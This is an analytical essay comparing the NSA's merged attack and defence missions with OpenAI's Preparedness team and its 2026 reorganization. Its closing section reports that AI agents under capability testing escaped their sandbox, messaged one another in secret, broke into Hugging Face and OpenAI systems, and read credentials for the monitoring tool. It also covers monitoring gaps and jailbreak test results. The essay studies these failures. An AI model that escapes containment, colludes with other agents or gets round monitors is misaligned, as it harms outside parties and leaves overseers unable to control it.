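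Inglis also thought the merger would help defence, the weaker side. The head of a signals intelligence directorate can treat defence as somebody else's job, but the head of Operations is responsible for both. In his view, the spies would now know that they had to devote resources to defence. This is a good argument if the agency judges its leaders on defence. If it judges them mainly on the intelligence they collect, they have gained control of the defenders' staff without any new reason to support the defenders' work.

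Critics feared that the larger mission would absorb the smaller one, and Inglis agreed that this was a real danger. Aid expected the defenders to keep going to the same meetings and doing the same work, but he called the change a demotion and suspected it was partly meant to save money. He also thought the plan had received less scrutiny than Hayden's earlier reorganization. The NSA replied that it had surveyed 4,500 employees, held 120 focus groups and interviewed 100 people inside and outside the agency. The national security blog emptywheel objected that Congress's intelligence committees were reviewing such a large decision mostly in secret. Its post *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016) compared the plan with the 2013 advice.

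### From the merger to the mission centers

Three years later, in October 2019, the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate started work under Anne Neuberger, a senior agency official. According to Matishak (2026), in *NSA to host a hacker reunion in bid to rebuild secretive unit*, the directorate was part of a push for public trust and was meant to give companies and other federal agencies more information about specific foreign threats. It did not simply restore the old division, because the NSA presented it as a way to unify foreign intelligence and cyber defence, and its staff were supposed to use what the spies learned. But outsiders once again had a visible organization to call, with a chief whose main job was defence, which looks like a partial concession to the critics of 2016.

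In July 2026 the NSA brought back the name Tailored Access Operations (TAO) for its team that broke into the hardest foreign networks, and prepared to give the unit its own building. TAO dated from the early 1990s and grew to more than 2,000 people. It had its own culture, and its hackers wore flip-flops to work in an otherwise buttoned-up agency. NSA21 had folded the unit into broader directorates, and the agency had renamed it Computer Network Operations. *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit* (Matishak, 2026) reports that former staff expected the changes to make operations faster and more inventive.

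In September 2026 General Rudd announced a larger overhaul, in which five mission centers would replace the existing directorates. The centers would cover China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence, and each would have its own chief. Matishak's sources expected TAO to go under global intelligence, which would put the agency's best-known attackers and its defenders in different centers. They did not know what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the changes would begin in October, and a former official expected the centers to be fully working by January 2027.

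Matishak's sources said the overhaul was meant to get intelligence to battlefields faster. It does not seem to have been meant to separate attack from defence. The new structure also cuts across the old divisions, because a China center would presumably need both people who spy on Chinese networks and people who know how Chinese hackers attack American ones. Nakasone, by then retired, called the overhaul "probably necessary" but said its success would depend on how the agency carried it out (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*).

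By then NSA21 had a poor reputation. Current and former officials told Matishak that it was a failure and had created more bureaucratic confusion. One former employee complained specifically that NSA21 had separated the developers who write hacking tools from the operators who use them, after the agency had been moving the two groups closer together. NSA21 had removed a boundary between attackers and defenders, but this complaint was about a new division it had created among the attackers.

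None of these officials is on record as saying that the NSA's spying side absorbed its defensive side, which was the main fear in 2016, though it may still have happened. The sources are mostly anonymous, and some may be nostalgic for TAO. Tim Kosiba, the deputy director who led TAO's revival, used to be its technical director. There is no public measure of how well the NSA defended anything before and after the merger, so "failure" here describes how insiders feel about the reorganization more than its effect on security.

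The agency's two best-known failures of this kind also began before NSA21, while attackers and defenders still had separate directorates, so the merger did not cause them.

### A random-number generator with a possible back door

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess, so a computer needs unpredictable numbers to make them. Someone who can predict those numbers can reconstruct the keys and read the messages without breaking the encryption itself.

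In 2006 NIST published a standard that contained four random-number generators. One, called Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It was much slower than the others. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which it is easy to multiply a point by a number but practically impossible to work out afterwards which number someone used. Calling the points P and Q, the generator works roughly as follows:

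1. It holds a secret number, *s*. It multiplies P by *s* and takes one coordinate of the result as its new secret, *t*.
2. It multiplies Q by *t*, takes the same coordinate of that result, drops 16 bits and outputs the rest as its random number.
3. For the next round, it multiplies P by *t* to get another secret, and so on.

Suppose an eavesdropper knows a number *e* for which P = *e*Q. They can take one output, try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits and recover the point *t*Q. Multiplying it by *e* gives *e*(*t*Q) = *t*(*e*Q) = *t*P, which contains the generator's next secret. A little more output shows which guess was right, and from then on the eavesdropper can predict everything the generator produces. The NSA supplied P and Q, and whoever picks these points can easily choose them so as to know *e* without anyone else being able to tell.

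Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, showed at a conference in 2007 that the Dual_EC_DRBG generator could contain a back door. They did not accuse anyone, since they had not shown that one existed. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator and reopened the standard for public comment. In December, Reuters reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million from the NSA to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly building in a flaw. NIST removed the generator from its draft standard in April 2014 and from the final standard in 2015.

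The NSA has never admitted to having *e*, so the evidence for a deliberate back door, though strong, is circumstantial. Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's research director, wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the generator as soon as researchers found the potential for a trapdoor, and called its failure to do so regrettable.

NIST consulted the NSA for its defensive expertise. If the allegation is true, the agency used that role to weaken systems it was meant to help protect, which is worse than keeping quiet about a flaw. A spy agency with no defensive mission would have had a harder time getting its design into an American security standard. An AI developer could similarly misuse its position by recommending a monitoring method that it privately knew how to evade.

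The back door may also have helped someone other than the NSA. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, a network equipment maker, disclosed that it had found unauthorized code in its firewalls. Outside researchers worked out that Juniper had been using Dual_EC_DRBG with its own Q, and that an intruder had replaced it with a different Q in 2012. With the matching secret number, the intruder could decrypt customers' traffic.

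The loss of trust outlasted the generator. In 2014, an advisory committee told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it where necessary. When the NSA proposed two ciphers, Simon and Speck, as international standards, experts from allied countries resisted, and Reuters reported in 2017 that several cited the earlier episode. The international committee rejected both ciphers in 2018, although nobody had published a practical attack on either. If the ciphers were sound, outsiders' distrust of the agency's attackers kept useful work by its defenders from becoming an international standard.

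### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool for breaking into Windows computers. It used a flaw in the software that lets machines on a network share files and printers, and it needed no mistake by the person using the computer. The main dates are:

- **By about 2012:** The NSA was using the flaw. The Washington Post later reported that it had done so for more than five years.
- **August 2016:** A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers appeared online and offered stolen NSA hacking tools for sale.
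- **Early 2017:** The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March.
- **14 April 2017:** The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.
- **12 May 2017:** WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment, began using it to spread from machine to machine. The United States later blamed North Korea.
- **27 June 2017:** NotPetya, which the United States attributed to Russia's military, used it as well, along with other methods.

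WannaCry reached 200,000 organizations in 150 countries, according to Matishak. In England it disrupted about a third of hospital trusts. The White House later estimated the damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion.

People who defend the NSA can point out that a patch was available for two months before WannaCry, that the victims had not installed it, and that the agency had warned Microsoft once it understood what the thieves might have. But many organizations take years to update their machines. If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, Microsoft would have fixed it five years before the attack, while it still supported Windows XP, an old system that did not receive a public patch for this flaw until after WannaCry had begun. The NSA also used EternalBlue to collect intelligence that former employees described to the Post as exceptional, but nobody outside the government can weigh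 that benefit against the harm.

The theft matters as much as the decision to keep the flaw. Keeping a flaw is a reasonable risk only while the flaw stays secret, and the NSA could not keep its tools safe. Prosecutors charged Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked in TAO, with keeping huge quantities of classified material at home, but investigators found no proof that he had passed it on. The public still doesn't know how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. An AI developer that keeps a collection of working jailbreaks, or a version of its model trained not to refuse, has the same reason to worry about theft.

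The combined mandate's contribution is harder to judge. An NSA with no defensive side would have had even less reason to report the flaw. A separate defensive agency would probably not have known about the flaw unless it had found it itself or the attackers had been obliged to share it. Separation alone would therefore not have prevented WannaCry. Someone outside the NSA also needed to know which flaws the agency was keeping secret and have the power to make it disclose them.

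### The equities process

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The process existed on paper by 2010 but had little effect at first. The President's Review Group proposed that White House staff manage these decisions and that the government normally get flaws fixed quickly (quoted in Lawfare's *Did President Obama Accept Recommendation 30?*). Disclosure became the default in 2014. An agency that wants to keep a flaw secret has to argue its case before a board chaired by the National Security Council, according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, from Columbia University's Journal of International Affairs. The White House published the rules in a charter in November 2017, six months after WannaCry (Sauter, 2017, *Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter*).

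The Equities Review Board has members from ten bodies: the White House budget office, the office of the director of national intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The Defense Department's group includes Cyber Command and the NSA, with both the offensive and the defensive sides of the agency represented. Under the charter, a flaw goes through these steps:

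1. An agency discovers a flaw that is not publicly known. It sends a description to the process's secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object. If one objects, the experts meet within seven business days to look for a compromise.
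4. If they find none, the board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can appeal to more senior officials through the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to tell the maker within seven business days. If it is to keep the flaw, the board looks at the case again every year.

The board considers four groups of criteria. The defensive criteria include how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do and whether a patch would reach the affected machines. The operational criteria cover how useful the flaw is for spying, policing or military action, and whether the government could get the same result another way. The other two groups cover the effects on relations with industry and with other countries. The charter gives no formula for combining these criteria, so two careful boards could decide the same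 case differently.

The NSA serves as the secretariat. It gets no extra vote, but it keeps the records and runs the timetable. Every other agency has to describe the flaws it finds to the organization with the most obvious use for them. Amy Gaudion, a law professor at Penn State, argued in about 2021 that this makes companies suspect a bias towards keeping flaws secret. She proposed moving the job to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian body that works with industry. One argument for leaving it with the NSA, which Gaudion acknowledged, is that the NSA has the staff and expertise.

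Gaudion also worried about an exception that may keep a flaw out of the process if the government obtained it under a confidentiality agreement, for example by buying it from a company or getting it from an ally. An agency that wanted to avoid the board could prefer sellers who insist on secrecy. One estimate put the NSA's 2013 budget for buying unknown flaws at $25.1 million. The process rests only on an agreement among agencies, and she wanted the president to establish it by executive order.

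In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. The rest were flaws that the makers fixed first or that the NSA kept for national security reasons. The figure leaves out how long the NSA used a flaw before disclosing it. EternalBlue would count as a disclosure because the agency eventually told Microsoft. The rate also gives a trivial flaw the same weight as one that could shut down hospitals.

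Later figures are only slightly more informative. In a Biden-era memo, the think tank Third Way called the American process the most mature of its kind but criticized the government for publishing no information about its decisions. The first public numbers appeared in 2025. The journalist Kim Zetter reported that agencies had disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, ten of which the board had reviewed in earlier years, but the government did not reveal how many it kept secret.

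Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) point out in *After the Flood* that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some flaws because they were so dangerous, so the process does not always set spies against defenders. They also argue that people using AI will find so many flaws that the government will have to change the process. The Record reported that Microsoft's monthly update in September 2026 covered nearly 1,000 flaws. A board that discusses contested cases individually could handle a few dozen a year, but probably not thousands. Old assumptions about keeping flaws secret may also fail, since an adversary with a similar model is more likely to find the same ones.

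### The Windows flaw of January 2020

On 14 January 2020 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Windows and credited the NSA with reporting it. The flaw, CVE-2020-0601, affected how Windows checks digital certificates, which show that a website or program comes from the company named on it. Windows compared a certificate's public key with one it already trusted but did not properly check the key's mathematical settings. An attacker could choose settings that made a matching private key easy to calculate, then sign a malicious program so that it appeared to come from a trusted company.

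Such a flaw would have been valuable to a spy agency. Neuberger told reporters that the NSA had not used it. The agency also took public credit, which it had never done for a Windows flaw. The Cybersecurity Directorate was then three and a half months old. Some observers praised a shift in culture from offence to defence, but OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* was more sceptical.

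This is the best public evidence that the NSA's combined mandate can help defenders. The agency had people skilled enough to find the flaw and a team ready to report it and explain to the public why the patch was urgent. But this is a single case, and the NSA chose to publicize it. An agency that disclosed flaws after exploiting them for years would have no reason to announce those cases in the same way. It is also unclear whether the new directorate changed the decision to disclose or mainly the announcement.

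### Britain and France

Britain keeps its defenders inside its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. The National Cyber Security Centre opened as part of GCHQ in October 2016, combining the agency's defensive arm with several smaller government groups. The government said that companies and the public needed a single source of advice, and that the centre would be more effective if it could draw on GCHQ's skills and secret intelligence. The centre has its own name, chief executive and public office in London, so outsiders can deal with it without feeling that they are visiting a spy agency.

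Britain published its equities process in November 2018. GCHQ runs it, but the chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre chairs the committee that oversees it, and the default is to disclose. This gives the defender more formal influence than the American process does, although the decisions stay within the intelligence community. In May 2019 Microsoft credited the centre with reporting BlueKeep, a flaw in older versions of Windows that could have let malware spread between machines much as WannaCry did. This was another case of a combined agency disclosing a flaw that its own attackers could have used.

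France separates cyber defence from cyber attack. Its national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, dates from 2009 and belongs to a secretariat under the prime minister. ANSSI has no offensive mission, and the foreign intelligence service and the armed forces carry out France's cyber attacks. In its 2018 cyber defence review, the government defended this separation by arguing that companies and citizens more readily accept the state's help when the people who inspect their networks do not also spy. It also contrasted the separation with the British and American approach and presented it as a protection for civil liberties.

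Under the French arrangement, no spy agency decides how hard the defenders should work, but ANSSI has to get intelligence about attackers from other organizations. The 2018 review set up a coordination centre so that ANSSI, the intelligence services and the military could share information during a crisis. It is hard to judge from public records whether this works as quickly as a conversation inside GCHQ. Separating the agencies also does not oblige French spies to reveal the flaws they find, so an exploit like EternalBlue could remain unknown to ANSSI until somebody else used it.

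## OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team, founded in October 2023, combined offensive and defensive work from the start, whereas the NSA merged two services that had long worked separately. The team measured whether new models could help cause a catastrophe and helped design measures to prevent one. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and divided its work by subject, which OpenAI denies.

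### Changes of leader

The team's first head was Aleksander Mądry, a machine-learning professor on leave from MIT. OpenAI asked the team to assess its models' capabilities, run internal red-teaming and help protect against the risks the team found. At the time, OpenAI's Safety Systems group dealt with misuse of existing products, and its Superalignment group studied how to control future systems smarter than people. Preparedness covered the models in between, which OpenAI was about to finish or release.

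In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Under it, OpenAI scored each model from low to critical in several risk areas, with and without safeguards, and could release the model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower. This approach, which OpenAI dropped in 2025, tied attack and defence closely together because it used the same tests for both.

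OpenAI moved Mądry to research on reasoning in July 2024, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him as head of Preparedness. By April 2025 Quiñonero Candela had stepped down, Obsolete reported in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI then spread the work out instead of naming a new head. A spokesperson said that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led the company's Safety Advisory Group for two months, was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which protections were necessary. But a former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

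OpenAI raised its protections during the months without a head of Preparedness, while the work was spread out. In June 2025 it set out stronger safeguards because its models were approaching its High threshold for biology, and in February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. No public evidence shows whether a dedicated head would have raised protections sooner or better. Testers had been under pressure even when Preparedness had a head. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days.

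At the end of 2025 OpenAI again looked for a single leader. It advertised a $555,000 salary for someone to build and coordinate capability evaluations, threat models and mitigations, a role that amounted to a combined mandate. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. He ran Preparedness for about five months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

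### How the April 2025 framework works

The second version of the framework, from April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could lead to severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

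Each category has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. In biology, for example, a High model could help a novice with basic training create a known threat, while a Critical model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one.

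A model that might reach a threshold goes through six steps:

1. Staff test its capabilities. They start with automated tests, each with a score, fixed in advance, that signals a possible crossing. "Deep dives" such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies can then check the results. This is attack work, and the framework leaves open whether the testers also build safeguards.
2. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs a deep dive. It will also judge the safeguards, so responsibility for attack and defence comes together here.
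3. Staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways in which the model could lead to severe harm, choose protections against each, and decide how to measure every protection and what level it must reach. This is defence work that relies on attackers for evidence. The framework does not require those attackers to be independent of the designers.
4. The advisory group weighs both reports and recommends release, further tests or stronger safeguards. Attack and defence are in the same hands.
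5. The chief executive, or a delegate, makes the decision. This person also provides the resources for both kinds of work, so the two are again in the same hands, which now also hold responsibility for the business.
6. The board can review and reverse the decision. The directors oversee both attack and defence but carry out neither.

In the invented example of the developer with 100 dangerous tasks, a combined team saved two weeks by starting on safeguards before the tests were finished. OpenAI tries to get the same head start with a rule that work on safeguards begins when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before anyone has formally decided that it has. Separate teams could follow this rule too if the testers shared early results.

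The second step is more fragile because a weak test can end the process before anybody writes a Safeguards Report. If a model scores below the warning levels on the automated tests, the advisory group may conclude that it is not dangerous and recommend nothing further. As an internal check, employees can ask for a summary of the results and report suspected violations. Outsiders test a model or its safeguards only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and can find a suitable tester.

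The advisory group has influence but little power. Its members serve one-year terms that the leadership can renew, and its recommendations are supposed to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". An outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible than the old one. But it objected that the framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

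The framework never mentions a Preparedness team. It gives duties to the advisory group, the leader of the safety organization, the company's leadership and the board, and refers to everyone else as "we" or "our team". OpenAI could therefore disband the team without technically breaking its rules, and the rules are little help in working out who does what after a reorganization.

### Later versions

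In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which supplements the Preparedness Framework rather than updating it. OpenAI (2026) said that the new document explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework because it needed an approach that also covered monitoring, alignment and security during training. Constantin (2026) reported this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, when OpenAI declared a model Critical for the first time, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 update of the framework.

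In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. The table of thresholds sets a stronger rule, which requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The appendix gives detailed examples only for the High standard, so when the first Critical model arrived, OpenAI had to work out much of the Critical standard while applying it.

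### The reorganization of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. He had held the post since 2024, and his work included dangerous capability evaluations. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* noted that this was the second time in under two years that the company had put its safety organization under a research leader.

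The company had also dissolved several other safety groups: Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness that October and Mission Alignment in February 2026. OpenAI had promised Superalignment a fifth of its computing power, but according to Obsolete, Fortune reported that the team never received that share. This is a fairly direct example of one mandate losing resources to another, though Superalignment did long-term research and was not responsible for testing models before release.

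The Financial Times reported in mid-August that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. OpenAI called the change streamlining, according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026). The company was preparing to go public, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to cut back on "side quests". On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

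The two accounts differ less than this exchange suggests:

| Point | Financial Times, as relayed by The Next Web | OpenAI | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the team | Disbanded at the end of July | Not disbanded | Yes |
| Responsibility for each risk | Senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biology and cyber | Separate research leaders for cyber, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement | No |
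| Who the risk leaders report to | Not specified | Saachi Jain, head of safety | Not contested |
| Scandinaro | Still at OpenAI, now working on self-improving AI | No objection reported | No |

The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a team. An employer could call several specialists who share a boss a team, while someone who remembers when they worked as a group under their own head could say the team was disbanded. It would be more useful to know who, if anyone, took over from Scandinaro as head of Preparedness, which OpenAI has not announced. OpenAI also hasn't explained whether the leader for cybersecurity, for example, is responsible for measuring what a model can do, for containing it, or for both.

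According to OpenAI, one person still oversees both mandates. Jain supervises all the risk leaders, and Glaese supervises the safety teams along with research. If each risk leader handles both tests and safeguards, the company has replaced one combined team with three smaller ones. If they only run tests, the mandates are now combined under an executive instead of within a team.

### Arguments for and against spreading the work

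Chen argued for the July changes because he wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A team that sees a model only when it is nearly finished can delay the launch or add a filter, but by then it is hard to change how the model was trained. Someone who attends the research meetings can object earlier, when changing course is easier.

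The Next Web gave a related argument for dividing Preparedness by subject. A central risk team's warnings can go ignored because its members assess systems that others build. A biologist who works beside the engineers training the model can explain a finding to them the same day. Many security organizations have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason.

The first objection is that nobody may see all the risks together, which matters in practice because they interact. OpenAI's framework describes how a model that is good at hacking and can also work for long periods without direction might get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitors, which would compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. A cyber specialist and the colleague in charge of self-improvement might each judge such a model manageable because they assume the monitoring works. Jain or the advisory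 group could notice this shared assumption, but only if somebody gives them the full technical details.

Critics also argue that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product. The person who approves its budget and promotions is responsible for producing better models, so the team may raise fewer objections without anyone telling it to. This criticism applies more to Glaese's new post than to the breakup of Preparedness, because a company could keep a single Preparedness team under a research executive, or divide the specialists among several teams and let them appeal directly to the board.

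Early influence and the power to delay a launch are most useful to a safety team at different times. During training, a researcher who will listen is probably more useful than a veto. In the last week before a launch, the veto is more useful because advice that would delay the launch by a month is easy to ignore. OpenAI's changes seem designed for the training stage, and the company has published nothing about how they affected the stage just before launch.

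### The Astra finding

The first test came on 7 August 2026, about a week after Preparedness reportedly ended. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of evaluations and expert advice. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

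OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and it extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. It also promised that government agencies and outside safety organizations would test the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

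This is evidence against the most pessimistic view of the reorganization, that nobody was left who could raise an alarm. Staff found the danger, and leadership accepted an interpretation of uncertain results that was bad for the company. The company also made its announcement more than a week before the press reported that it had disbanded Preparedness, so it was not responding to that story.

The finding is weaker evidence that the new structure works well. The people who had worked on Preparedness were apparently still at the company, and a week is too short for their habits to fade or their tests to be replaced. The cautious decision may have resulted more from the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after which OpenAI had already paused some training. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed who made the August decision. It would support Chen's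 case for integration if Glaese or Jain pushed for it, but would support the critics if the old Preparedness staff had to push it through over their objections.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported on 25 July that some outside experts thought OpenAI might have crossed its own thresholds before the intrusion came to light. The company had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High. If that rating was too low, the mistake dates from before the team's reported end, and critics of the reorganization would have to explain why it happened under the structure they preferred.

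On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. Its testers had begun with ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, they built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. The testers seem to have made a serious effort to elicit Astra's capabilities, since a team that wanted a reassuring result could have stopped well before building a second benchmark.

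In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had classifiers and monitoring in place for requests the model did not refuse. The framework requires a target for each safeguard, but the post did not give the target for this one, so readers cannot tell whether 91.5% met it comfortably or barely. OpenAI's own staff had measured the danger, built the protections and tested them, and the company's leaders had accepted the result.

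OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported two days earlier. Observers who trust OpenAI can conclude that the delay was short because people who understood both the attacks and the safeguards worked quickly, while others can conclude that the product schedule set the deadline for the safeguards.

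In August, OpenAI made one change that gives safety staff more power. When its new monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. But the rule applies to individual training runs and tests, and a decision to release a model still goes to the chief executive.

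### Reading the order of events

The disbanding of Preparedness cannot have caused OpenAI to lose control of its models, because the intrusion came before the team's reported end. Moving safety staff closer to research probably did not lead to the Astra finding either, although the finding came soon after. Astra's capabilities had been growing through months of training, and someone would have tested them that summer under any organizational structure.

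A third factor could also have produced most of the sequence. OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing while its models were improving rapidly. The listing gave the company a reason to simplify its structure, and the improvement made both accidents and alarming test results more likely. Reorganizations, incidents and pauses would then have clustered in the same few weeks even if none of them had caused another.

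### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 that he had resigned after three and a half years at the company. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

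Robinson's main objection was to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). One of the main hopes for a combined mandate is that attackers and defenders who work closely together can repair a flaw faster after finding it, but a fast repair comes too late if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

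Robinson's departure is probably weak evidence against the July reorganization. He had worked under every arrangement the company tried, including the years when Preparedness had its own head, and he blamed the culture rather than a missing rule or a particular reporting line. He was well placed to know how the safety reports were written under deadline, but he is one person, and readers cannot check his judgement because they cannot see the internal drafts and arguments behind it.

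He wanted AI companies to become more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where redundant systems stop a single human error from becoming a disaster. For a safety organization, this suggests that having a second group repeat the crucial tests matters more than choosing between one Preparedness team and several specialists. OpenAI took a limited step in that direction with November's embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The arrangements it announced include a secure workspace on its premises, discussions with employees, a process for settling disputes and rules on publication.

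## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

A few weeks before OpenAI reportedly broke up its Preparedness team, the company's safety testing damaged an outside business. Staff were measuring how well new models could attack computer systems when some of the models got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), nobody had told the models to do this, and OpenAI did not find out until a week later.

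The intruders were agents, meaning copies of a model that work on their own with software tools. Each was supposed to do its own task separately from the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

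The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth (2026) pointed out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the same behaviour could have done much more harm inside a hospital or a power grid.

### Testing with the safeguards off

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. As is usual in capability elicitation, OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

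Without those safeguards, containment depended on the sandbox, the limits on network access and the staff who answered alerts. The sandbox let agents reach some shared internal services they needed for their work, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in one of them.

OpenAI also had closer monitoring, in which automated systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many of the company's large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI said it had concentrated on the workloads it considered riskiest, where an advanced model could have access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. The hacking tests also gave an advanced model tools, and only the sandbox was supposed to keep it away from sensitive systems and networks. OpenAI therefore seems to have relied on the sandbox when it decided to leave the tests out,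 and this monitoring was not in place when the sandbox failed.

The need to measure full capability explains why OpenAI switched off the classifiers, but not why monitoring was missing. A monitor that only alerts staff does not lower a model's score, so OpenAI could have measured full capability while watching the model closely. This would have required some computing power and staff time.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be slightly generous, since the company improved its monitors using what it learned from its investigation. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI had already received one in June.

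### The decisions from May to July

*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) focuses on the timing in OpenAI's account. The first warning came in late May, almost eight weeks before the company stopped the tests, when an unnamed internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

OpenAI has not said whether this team could have stopped the work, or whom the team told. New research models were in training at the time, so a halt could have interrupted an expensive run. The behaviour may also have looked fairly routine, because models in training often find unintended shortcuts, which OpenAI's staff regularly patch.

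On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using a message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

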